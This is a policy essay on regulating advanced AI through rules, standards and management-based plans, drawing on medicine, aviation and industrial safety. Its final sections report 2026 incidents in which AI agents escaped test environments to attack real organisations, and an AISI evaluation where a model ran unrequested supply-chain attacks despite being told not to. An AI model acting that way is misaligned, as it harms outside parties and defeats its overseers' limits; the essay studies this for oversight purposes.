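Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analyses that last option. In his terms, a rule settles what the law requires before people act, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves an official or a court to decide afterwards what the law required. Both examples regulate inputs, so Kaplow's distinction concerns how precisely the law specifies care, not whether it penalises carelessness or harm.

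A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because somebody has to settle the details in advance, but a standard takes more work to apply, because people have to predict what it requires of them and officials have to decide each case. A detailed rule is therefore more worthwhile when it will apply to many similar cases. Millions of drivers use the same roads in much the same way, so it is worth working out a speed limit once.

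Developers release few advanced AI models, so a detailed testing rule may not save enough to cover the cost of developing it. Suppose the rule costs $10 million to develop, and checking a model against it costs $500,000 less than judging the model under a general standard. The rule saves money only if it applies to more than 20 models before it goes out of date. Five developers that each release two major models a year would take two years to reach 20. If the models differ so much that the rule suits only half of them, it has to last four years to break even.

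Because developers differ, a single rule can fail even if the regulator knows exactly what each developer needs. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of developer, and each kind needs a different measure. A rule that requires one measure for all of them is right for only a quarter, which is below the 28% threshold, and it loses an average of $5 million a year per developer. The regulator could write four rules, but would then have to develop each one for very few companies.

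Rarity is only a partial argument for standards. If one mistake could be disastrous, a regulator may want to settle certain requirements beforehand, even at great expense, and developers may need to know exactly what to do. But a regulator can also apply a standard before a catastrophe happens. It can judge a developer's conduct after the developer has written its safety plan or finished its tests, while there is still time to stop a release.

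### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the most advanced AI systems. Requirements can range from a principle, such as that these systems should be safe and secure, to a specific rule, such as that developers must follow a particular testing protocol. They recommend that regulators mostly begin with principles, closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build their own expertise. They think regulators should probably move towards rules as practice matures.

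The recommendation rests on seven stated assumptions. Two are that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly and that many safety practices are still new, and both imply high costs of discovery and updating. Two others resemble Prendergast's model, in that developers are best placed to improve safety practices but do not have the same interests as the public. The last three are that regulators have limited expertise and information, that they are still better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that large developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach may be better if these assumptions are wrong.

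The proposal depends heavily on the assumption that regulators can judge practices better than they can prescribe them. This is plausible in many cases. A reviewer may notice that a developer's plan contains no protection against theft by its own staff, without being able to design that protection. But the reviewer still has to know enough to recognise a good plan, and a developer that understands its model better than the reviewer does can write a persuasive bad one. The proposal therefore needs close oversight and greater expertise. If a government adopted the principles without paying for either, it would no longer have to specify inputs, but it would lose most of its control over them.

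Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles are more expensive to enforce and give developers less certainty. Specific rules are easier to enforce but can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. The right balance can vary between requirements, and some could be rules from the start. The arithmetic above suggests that these should be measures that are cheap, suit every developer and are unlikely to become useless, such as keeping records of safety tests.

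### Letting firms write the plan

Management-based regulation can use a developer's knowledge without relying on rare outcomes. Coglianese and Lazer argue that it is most useful where results are hard to measure and firms differ. In the example with four kinds of developer, a regulator that let each one choose the measure it needs could gain $130 million a year per developer, instead of losing $5 million with a single mandate. The regulator would also learn from developers' plans what different developers do, which would make it easier to write good rules later.

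That gain depends on developers choosing the right measures, and they may prefer cheap ones. Suppose a developer can put either the $50 million measure in its plan or a useless substitute that costs $5 million. If the regulator only requires a plan and checks that the developer follows it, the developer can choose the substitute, comply fully and save $45 million a year. The prospect of a $1 billion penalty after a catastrophe offsets only $9 million of that saving, so the developer would still choose the substitute.

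Prendergast's model gives some theoretical support to this objection. An agent paid for effort and free to choose any project works on the one it likes best. Partial delegation works better in the model, but only because the agent has a single favourite and is otherwise willing to choose what is best for the principal. A developer that cares about cost ranks all measures by cost, so if the regulator rules out the cheapest, the developer may choose the next cheapest.

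This problem tends to be less serious when the developer's interests overlap more with the public's. In Prendergast's example with two projects, an agent whose tastes are unrelated to the principal's interests still prefers the better project half the time, by chance. If the agent prefers it three-quarters of the time, σ must be twice as large before paying for output is worthwhile. Developers have commercial reasons to prevent some failures and can probably plan for those with little supervision, but the problem remains for expensive precautions that mainly protect third parties.

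The regulator can also penalise inadequate plans. In the example, even with the fine after a catastrophe, the developer is $36 million a year better off using the substitute. If the fine for an inadequate plan is $200 million, a reviewer can deter the substitute by being just 18 percentage points more likely to reject it than the real measure. A reviewer who rejected 80% of substitutes and 10% of real measures would easily deter the substitute. One who rejected 38% and 20% would barely deter it, and a careful developer would pay an average of $40 million a year in undeserved fines. So fairly weak expertise may be enough to influence developers, but at a high cost to the careful ones.

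Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, find that when monitoring is costly, a principal should spend more on assessing the tasks that an agent is more tempted to neglect. Reviewers of an AI developer's plan should therefore look most closely at measures that are expensive, delay a release or make the product less attractive. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) warned in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that checking only some tasks can draw effort away from the rest, so reviewers would also have to watch for neglect of other measures. White and Hanley's suggestion of targeting variables that are costly to fake would help too, since an impressive document costs a developer much less to produce than a working control.

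The regulator could instead remove the saving by requiring the developer to spend $50 million a year on safety measures of its own choice. The useless measure would then no longer cost less than the right one. The $1 billion accident penalty was too small to make the developer spend the money, but it would now make the right measure $9 million a year more attractive than the useless one. The regulator wouldn't have to know which measure is right. The scheme fails, though, if the developer can count as safety work a project that also improves its product by more than $9 million a year. Somebody therefore still has to decide what counts as safety spending, which is a smaller specification problem but may not be an easy one.

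## Evidence from medicine, aviation and industrial regulation

Input-based accountability is only as good as the link between the inputs a regulator can check and the harm it wants to prevent. There is too little experience with AI to measure that link, but other industries have relied on inputs for decades. Researchers have compared input-based and outcome-based accountability in Indian maternity care by paying some providers for following guidelines and others for having healthier patients.

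### Paying for guidelines or for health

*Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that ran in rural Karnataka, India, from late 2012 to late 2014. The researchers randomly assigned 140 private maternity-care providers in small facilities to an input contract, an outcome contract or a control group. Five dropped out, leaving 38 with input contracts, 53 with outcome contracts and 44 controls. All three groups received the same guidelines from the World Health Organization and the Indian government.

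The input contract paid providers for following the guidelines in five areas, from care in pregnancy to advice on looking after a newborn. In childbirth care, for example, a provider earned 750 rupees (about $15) for each percentage point above 65% in the share of recommended care its patients received. The outcome contract paid for low rates of three conditions: post-partum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after birth), pre-eclampsia (a blood pressure disorder of pregnancy) and sepsis (a dangerous response to infection). A provider earned 850 rupees for each percentage point its haemorrhage rate was below 35%. It also earned 15,000 rupees if none of its newborn patients died. Under either contract, a provider could earn up to about 150,000 rupees, slightly more than 15% of a specialist doctor's salary, and could not lose money.

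The researchers interviewed 2,895 mothers, usually within three weeks of the birth, to measure both care and health. They had first checked their questions by observing 150 deliveries and later asking the mothers what had happened. Providers did not know which questions would determine their pay. Turning away risky patients would void their contracts.

In the control group, 36.5% of mothers had a haemorrhage. The input contract reduced this rate by 8.4 percentage points (23%) and the outcome contract by 7.4 (20%). The difference between the two contracts is not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to show that they were equally good. The 95% confidence interval for each reduction runs from two or three percentage points to 13 or 14.

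Neither contract significantly changed the rates of pre-eclampsia, sepsis or newborn death. Providers can do little to prevent pre-eclampsia, and 99% of those in the control group already wore gloves during delivery, an important precaution against sepsis.

It is less clear how the input contract reduced haemorrhage, because none of the five areas of care it paid for improved measurably. Providers under both contracts were about 7 percentage points more likely than controls to stock drugs that reduce bleeding after birth. That could explain the reduction, but Mohanan and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.

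Providers under the outcome contract also gave mothers less advice on newborn care, the kind of diversion of effort that Holmström and Milgrom warned about. The bonus for avoiding newborn deaths did little to prevent this, perhaps because deaths were so rare that a provider had little influence over its chance of earning it. A provider whose newborn death rate matched the state average of 25 per 1,000 had about a 59% chance of seeing no deaths among 21 births, the average number surveyed per provider. Complications during childbirth cause only about a tenth of newborn deaths. Preventing all of those deaths would have raised the provider's chance of the bonus to 62%, an increase worth about 500 rupees. Providers under the input contract were paid for giving this advice and did not cut back on it.

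### Why the outcome contract cost more

Providers earned an average of 13,850 rupees under the input contract and 56,812 rupees under the outcome contract. Mohanan and colleagues suggest that the difference may include compensation for risk, since a provider with an outcome contract could work hard and still have patients who did badly by chance. But much of the difference comes from the payment formulas, which the researchers set with the same maximum and without negotiating with the providers.

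A provider that eliminated haemorrhage would have earned 29,750 rupees for it, so at least 27,000 rupees of the average outcome payment must have been for the other three conditions, none of which improved. Chance probably raised the average payment too, because the contract paid providers whose haemorrhage rate was below 35% but could not charge those whose rate was above it. With 21 patients, a provider's rate typically varies by about 10 percentage points through chance alone, which is more than the whole effect of the contract.

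Mohanan and colleagues call the similar health gains a "convenient accident". They say they are "unable to draw inferences about efficiency" because they tried only one rate of pay for each contract. A less generous outcome contract might have reduced haemorrhage just as much. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes paying for inputs as the more cost-effective design in its summary, *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*. That is true of the two contracts in the trial, but not necessarily of input and outcome contracts in general.

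Outcome contracts seemed to suit better-qualified providers. Under these contracts, the haemorrhage rate was 9 percentage points lower for providers with specialist obstetric training than for those without it, and the specialists were more likely to report trying new methods. Under input contracts, qualifications made no significant difference. This fits Prendergast's argument, since paying for results is most useful when the agent knows how to produce them. The evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the researchers could not assign qualifications at random.

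*Different Strokes for Different Folks?* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the study, again reports comparable reductions in haemorrhage and a fourfold difference in payments. It concludes more cautiously that qualified providers "may have performed better" under outcome contracts.

An earlier analysis of the trial also gave a different main result. *Input-based versus Output-based Incentive Contracts in Health Care* (Mohanan, Miller and colleagues, 2016), presented at a conference, reported that input contracts reduced haemorrhage by 28% and outcome contracts did not improve health. 3ie's *Improving maternal and child health programmes in India*, a 2020 summary by one of the trial's funders, still gives that result. The later papers are more complete and deserve more weight, but such a large change is a reason not to rely heavily on the estimate for outcome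 contracts.

### A checklist that changed practice but not health

The Karnataka trial found that paying for inputs improved health, but it found no measurable rise in the inputs overall. A much larger trial in northern India found the reverse, a rise in inputs with no measurable health benefit. It tested the WHO's Safe Childbirth Checklist, which covers 28 practices, such as washing hands and giving a drug to prevent bleeding. These practices target the main avoidable causes of death in childbirth.

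Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) report the results of this trial, known as BetterBirth, in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*. They matched 120 government health facilities in Uttar Pradesh in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to receive eight months of coaching in how to use the checklist. The coaches visited about 42 times on average. They did not provide money, clinical training or medical supplies.

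Independent nurses observed births in 30 of the facilities and recorded whether staff carried out 18 of the practices. After two months, staff in the coached facilities performed 73% of these practices, compared with 42% in the others. By 12 months, four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62% and 44%.

The researchers then followed about 157,000 mothers and their babies, counting stillbirths, deaths of mothers or babies within a week, and serious complications for mothers. At least one of these occurred in 15.1% of births in the coached facilities and 15.3% in the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 17% reduction in risk to an 18% increase. The trial therefore cannot quite rule out the 15% reduction it was designed to detect, but its best estimate is almost no effect.

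Semrau and colleagues still consider the practices worth following, because each has its own supporting evidence. Staff may not have followed them consistently enough. Even after coaching, they used proper hand hygiene in only 35% of births. They started skin-to-skin contact between mother and baby in 79% of births but maintained it for an hour in only 19%. They measured blood pressure more often, which helps only if someone acts on the readings, but did not give more magnesium sulfate, a drug that prevents seizures in women with severe pre-eclampsia. Staff may also have lacked skills or supplies that the checklist could not provide.

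A regulator looking only at the adherence figures would have considered the programme a success. The figures were also a fair guide to the quality of care. *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?* (Semrau, Miller and colleagues, 2020), a later analysis of 3,274 observed births, found that each additional practice staff carried out was associated with 22% lower odds that a baby born alive would die within a week.

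If the practices had caused all of this difference, performing three more at each birth would have halved the odds of death. Coaching added about five or six practices per birth at first and still about three at 12 months, but the trial found no significant reduction in newborn deaths. The number of practices probably partly reflected other things, such as a better-run facility or healthier patients. Some of the association also arose because deaths led staff to skip practices. Staff generally did not weigh babies who had died, so babies who were not weighed appeared to have three times the death rate of those who were.

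Holmström's principle concerns whether a signal reveals care. It doesn't address whether an agent can improve the signal without improving safety. Adherence to the checklist may have been good evidence of quality before coaches tried to raise it, and worse evidence afterwards. Semrau and colleagues conclude that researchers have yet to identify the minimum set of critical practices, so the specification problem is only partly solved even in childbirth, where doctors have evidence for each practice separately.

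### Software that cannot be tested enough

Littlewood and Strigini noted that aviation regulators judge critical flight software by how the manufacturer develops and checks it, because no test could last long enough to show that failures are sufficiently rare. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way to show that software meets the agency's rules.

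The process starts with a safety assessment of the aircraft. Engineers consider what would happen if each function failed, and the worst credible effect determines the level of assurance the software needs. Higher levels require more objectives and more thorough testing.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision independently |
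| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each possible result |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | The main requirements, with no set coverage of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing under the standard |

Suppose the software should deploy a brake if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has selected the brake or the wheels are spinning fast. At level C, tests have to run the line of code that deploys the brake. At level B, they also have to include a case where the brake should not deploy. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the result while the other two stay the same. Four well-chosen tests are enough to show this, out of eight possible combinations of the conditions.

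The developer has to plan this work, write down what the software should do, and trace each requirement through the design and code to a test. The developer must also explain or remove any code that doesn't correspond to a requirement. At level A, someone other than the author must check 30 of the objectives. The standard lets developers choose many of their methods, so it resembles management-based regulation, though it is much more specific about what the work must achieve.

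The software levels in DO-178C describe only how much work the developer has done. DO-178C warns engineers not to derive a failure rate from a level, and it does not claim that level A software will fail less than once in a billion hours.

Airliners have flown with software developed in this way for decades, and accidents due to coding errors have been extremely rare. It is difficult to know how much the standard contributed to this, because airliners also have backup systems and trained pilots, and their manufacturers have strong commercial reasons to prevent crashes.

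A process that compares software with its requirements can also miss a mistake in the requirements. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that a faulty unit had sent false readings to the flight computers, and that the computers' method for filtering out bad data could not handle one rare pattern of false readings. This was the only known case of that weakness leading to such a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft.

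### The 737 MAX

A mistake about requirements had far worse consequences for Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, two of which crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor caused a system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The software worked as Boeing had designed it, but the design relied on a single sensor at a time and allowed MCAS to activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

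Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. In a 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not included the sensor failure, so the test pilots did not face the several alarms it would set off at once. A "catastrophic" classification should have ruled out the design, because FAA guidance did not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

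Boeing made the classification that later checks depended on, and it stood to save time and money if that classification was low. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made the system's full effect hard to recognise.

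The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure in that role, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. When a regulator verifies an input mainly through the company's own staff and documents, that input is weaker evidence than the length of the documents suggests.

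The 737 MAX case is evidence for independent checks on the assumptions that determine how much scrutiny a system receives. It is weaker evidence against relying on process, though it is sometimes used that way, because it does not show that relying on outcomes would have worked better. Boeing already had a great deal to lose from a crash and still was not careful enough. By January 2020, it estimated the cost of the crashes and the grounding that followed at more than $18 billion.

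Outcomes did reveal what the process had missed, but regulators were slow to act. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It told airlines to remind pilots of the correct procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors and does not activate repeatedly.

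### When firms write their own plans

Most evaluations of management-based regulation concern harms that are frequent enough to count. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) studied 14 US states that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. It used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes in pollution at plants that had to write plans with changes at plants elsewhere.

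Plants subject to the planning laws reduced their toxic releases by about 30% more than other plants did, even though the laws generally didn't require them to carry out their plans. This suggests that many managers found improvements worth making once they had to look for them. The effect was no longer detectable after about six years, perhaps because the plants had by then made the cheap improvements.

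The 30% figure is uncertain for two reasons. States did not adopt the laws at random, so those with planning laws may have differed in other ways that changed over time. The plants also reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they used in large enough amounts. A plant that reduced its use to just below the reporting threshold would appear to have eliminated its releases. Bennear later estimated, in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

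A study of workplace safety in California suggests that what inspectors check matters a good deal. Since 1991, the state has required employers to have a written programme for finding hazards, correcting them, training workers and investigating injuries. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, a RAND report (Mendeloff et al., 2012), examined injury rates after inspections. Citing employers for not having a proper written programme, the most common violation, had no measurable effect. When inspectors looked further and cited employers for failing to train workers, correct hazards or investigate injuries, injury rates fell by more than 20% over the next two years.

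Inspectors do not choose at random which employers to cite. Some inspections may have followed an unusually bad year, after which injuries would have tended to fall anyway. The evidence that inspections themselves reduce injuries is stronger. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The inspections covered many kinds of safety rules, so the study does not isolate the effect of requiring a plan, but it shows that checking inputs on site can reduce harm.

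Food safety rules are harder to evaluate because they often combine planning with other requirements. In 2001, the US Food and Drug Administration required juice producers to adopt the same hazard analysis system that meat and poultry plants were using. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, estimated that the rule prevented roughly 500 illnesses a year. But the rule also sets a performance standard, requiring producers to reduce the most important harmful microbes 100,000-fold, so either the planning or the standard could have produced the benefit.

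It is even harder to tell whether regulation prevents rare disasters. Since 1992, American law has required plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to analyse and manage their risks, and those rules covered the Texas City refinery that exploded in 2005. Nobody knows how many other explosions the rules prevented, so this one does not show that they failed. For the same reason, the results for pollution and workplace injuries may not apply to catastrophes at the same plants.

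### How far the evidence applies to AI

The Karnataka trial tested both kinds of contract under favourable conditions. Doctors already knew that certain drugs reduce bleeding after birth, and more than a third of mothers in the control group had a haemorrhage. AI regulators have no equally proven safety measure to require, and catastrophes are too rare to count in the same way. The outcome in the trial most like an AI catastrophe is newborn death, which was uncommon and largely outside the providers' control, though still far more common than AI catastrophes are likely to be. Paying for that outcome had no measurable effect on it, and the related care got worse.

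BetterBirth is more troubling for anyone who wants to require AI safety practices. Its practices had better evidence than most AI safety practices do, yet raising adherence to them did not detectably improve health. The trial could show this only because it followed 157,000 births, and an AI regulator could not run a comparable trial. Suppose a required practice would reduce a developer's yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. To have a good chance of detecting even that large an effect, a trial would need more than 1,000 developer-years with the practice and as many without it. With ten developers, this would take over two centuries. A useless practice could therefore stay in the rules indefinitely, with every developer following it.

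Aviation has the same problem with rare outcomes but has had much longer to refine its inputs. RTCA published the first version of its software standard in 1982 and has revised it three times. Engineers could also learn from accidents and incidents that did not destroy the industry. The standard assumes that engineers can write down what the software should do and trace each part of the code to a requirement. They can do this for many of the controls around an AI model, such as the software that restricts access to its weights, but not for the model itself, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that no engineer wrote to meet a particular requirement.

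The studies of pollution and workplace safety may be the closest guide to how AI developers would respond to a duty to write their own plans. Developers might find cheap improvements when they first review their precautions seriously, as many factories seem to have done. But a developer usually cannot measure whether a change has reduced the risk of catastrophe, as a factory manager can with emissions or injuries, so it may not know which parts of its plan to keep. The Californian evidence also suggests that a regulator would gain little from checking only that a plan exists. Its inspectors would have to find out whether staff follow the plan, which would require enough access and expertise.

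## Near misses and test results as substitutes for rare outcomes

When catastrophes are too rare to count and a regulator cannot be sure that the practices it requires prevent them, it can look for evidence between practices and outcomes, such as precursors and test results. A precursor is an event on the path to a rare harm that happens more often than the harm itself, such as a near miss. A test result can serve a similar purpose if the test simulates the conditions in which the harm might occur.

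The careful developer described earlier has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careless one has a 1% chance. If one precursor in a hundred turns into a catastrophe, the careless developer has one precursor a year on average, and the careful one has one every ten years. A year without a precursor raises the regulator's belief that the developer is careful from 50% to 71%, about as much as a century without a catastrophe would. A penalty of about $56 million per precursor is enough to make $50 million of care worthwhile, whereas the penalty for a catastrophe would have to be $5.6 billion.

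### What makes a useful precursor

These gains occur only if the developer's care affects the precursor and the precursor is a step toward the harm the regulator wants to prevent.

The yearly risk of catastrophe is the yearly number of precursors multiplied by the chance that each becomes a catastrophe. In the example, care reduces the number of precursors. Suppose instead that both developers have one precursor a year, but the careful developer's monitoring stops 999 out of 1,000 precursors and the careless developer's stops 99 out of 100. The yearly risks are the same as before, but the regulator can no longer tell which developer is careful by counting precursors. It would have to find out what stopped each one and how reliable that safeguard was.

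A count can also respond strongly to care and still be useless if the care addresses a different hazard. The oil company BP relied on such a count before one of the worst American industrial accidents of recent decades.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, urged BP to set up an independent review. The resulting panel, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker and usually called the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's US refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

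The panel distinguished between personal safety and process safety. Personal accidents, such as falls and vehicle accidents, usually hurt one worker at a time. Process accidents are fires, explosions and releases of dangerous materials, which can kill many people at once. They come from problems such as leaks, corrosion and excessive pressure.

Before the explosion, BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety. It had significantly improved personal safety, and it took the falling injury rates as a sign that its processes were acceptably safe too. The panel concluded that this gave the company a false sense of confidence. More care did lower the injury rate, but the precautions that prevent falls do little to stop pressure from building up in a tower.

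More relevant precursors were available. The Chemical Safety Board's early findings covered 17 start-ups of the tower at the centre of the accident in the five years to March 2005 (Insurance Journal, 2005). In most of them, pressure and liquid levels were abnormally high, and on several occasions the relief valves probably opened. BP did not investigate these start-ups as near misses. The Board's later summary (CSB) adds that the unit had a long history of releases and fires.

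These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Investigators examined this tower's history because it was involved in the explosion, and other towers may have had abnormal start-ups without a disaster. The Baker Panel's charter also excluded determining the cause of the accident from its work. Its report is good evidence that BP misread its injury rates, but it does not show that a better measure would have prevented the explosion.

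Collecting better measures would not have been enough. BP tracked some measures relevant to process safety, but the Baker Panel thought the company had not understood or accepted what they indicated. The panel also believed the refineries probably underreported near misses. It found that BP had not established a trusting and open environment between managers and workers at three of the five refineries.

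The panel warned that people can become complacent as time passes without an accident, forgetting why a control exists and starting to tolerate departures from safe practice. If so, risk can rise even during a long period without accidents.

The oil industry has since adopted more specific measures. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754, which sorts process safety indicators into four tiers. The top two count leaks and other unplanned releases by severity. The third covers challenges to safety systems, such as pressure rising past a safe limit, and the fourth covers inputs such as overdue inspections. BP had most reason to investigate the kinds of events in the middle two tiers.

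### How close a reactor came to core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* identifies near misses at nuclear plants and ranks them by the probability that they would have led to damage to the reactor's core. The NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

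Analysts start from what happened and work out what else would have had to fail. In a simplified example, a storm cuts a plant's outside power. Core damage would then require both backup generators to fail, each with a 1 in 50 chance, and staff to fail to restore power in time, with a 1 in 20 chance. If these failures are independent, the event's score, which is the chance of core damage, is 1 in 50,000. If one generator had been out of service for repairs, the same storm would score 1 in 1,000. The score therefore reflects how well the plant had maintained its remaining defences, which a count of power cuts would not show.

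The NRC also scores periods when equipment was unavailable but nothing else went wrong, by estimating how much the risk of core damage rose during that time. An event or condition counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand. In a ten-year review, the NRC documented 138 precursors. The last significant one dated from 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten most of the way through part of the reactor vessel's lid. If all 138 had received the minimum score, their total would have been less than a seventh of the score needed for one significant precursor.

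The programme is less useful for judging individual companies. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* explains that its main purpose has been to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants, and that it relies on events the plants themselves report. Most reports also turn out to be irrelevant or minor. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, only 52 candidates, or 11.4%, passed the first two rounds of screening in the 2013 fiscal year. The NRC holds individual plants to account through a separate system that grades inspection findings from green to red. Worse grades lead to more inspections.

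No AI regulator could calculate comparable scores today. Engineers know from long experience how often pumps and generators fail, but nobody has similar figures for an AI model's safeguards, or an agreed list of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. A regulator could still ask the same questions about each near miss: what kept it from becoming a catastrophe, what else would have had to go wrong, and whether the developer had planned that defence or was lucky.

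### AI agents outside their tests

In 2026, several AI agents reached real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises the main cases. In July, agents broke out of an internal OpenAI test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had accessed three organisations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then found that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people and organisations.

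| Incident | When it happened | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were the likely cause |
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July |
| Agents in an AISI test targeted outsiders | 25–28 July | AISI detected the incident on 28 July and disclosed it on 4 August |

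The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the Anthropic incidents went back to April. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had also broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

These incidents are reasonable precursors of two harms, a serious cyberattack and the loss of control over an AI system. In each incident, an agent acted outside the limits people intended for it, which would probably be a step toward either harm. The incidents provide very little evidence about the risk of other catastrophes, such as a terrorist using a model to help make a biological weapon.

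More care could also have prevented at least some of the incidents. Anthropic eventually identified four, and it reports that the same evaluation partner had built the tests in all of them. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Somebody could have checked the connection before the tests began. Counting four incidents overstates the evidence, though, because they involved the same partner and the same kind of error, so they are closer to one failure of care than to four.

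The AISI incident has the same problem. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of these, agents acted against real people and organisations without authorisation, according to an AISI statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 separate actions, all of which researchers tied to a few connected behaviours. A regulator with a fixed penalty per precursor would have to decide whether to count one event, 10 or 19.

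It would also have to decide whose carelessness to penalise. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the models, but AISI had designed the test. By OpenAI's account, AISI allowed live internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the models' underlying ability. But the task named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several they were not. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Since the models faced the same kinds of test, the difference between them is better evidence about the developers than the total is. According to AISI's technical report, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

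How long each incident took to discover and disclose may be as informative as the incident itself. AISI detected its incident within three days of the activity starting and published it a week later. OpenAI did not discover that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until after Hugging Face had made the attack public, which suggests a weakness in how OpenAI monitored them. Some of Anthropic's incidents became public more than three months after they happened.

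Anthropic then searched its records for further cases. It scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. This result deserves some caution because the company used its own model for the review. But a developer that never searched would have fewer incidents to disclose, so a short list of disclosed incidents can result from either good control or a poor search.

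### Test results as simulated outcomes

A test can put models from different developers in the same situation, and nobody has to wait for an incident. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) report such a test by AISI in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They generated 100 scenarios in which a model faced a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be available. They checked whether the model would attack targets outside the exercise without being asked to. Other AI models simulated the outside world's responses, so the tested model could not cause real harm.

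GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, carried out a complete unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. AISI ran each scenario five times, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. But even if each model had only 90 independent results, the gap between Astra and Sol would be more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

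The 29.2% figure is the chance that Astra attacks once it is in a situation AISI designed to tempt it, not the chance that an ordinary use ends in an attack. Like an NRC score, it is a conditional probability. Suppose such situations arise 1,000 times a year in real use and the developer's safeguards stop 99% of attempted attacks. Astra would then carry out about three attacks a year and Sol fewer than one. If better safeguards stopped 99.9% of Astra's attempts, its total would fall to about 0.3 a year, below Sol's. AISI switched the safeguards off, so its test measures only one part of OpenAI's care.

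Small changes to a test can also change the result considerably. In the 10 scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing, AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs in which Astra took unrequested action against outsiders fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49. A regulator might reasonably consider the second result more serious, because Astra had by then been clearly told not to attack.

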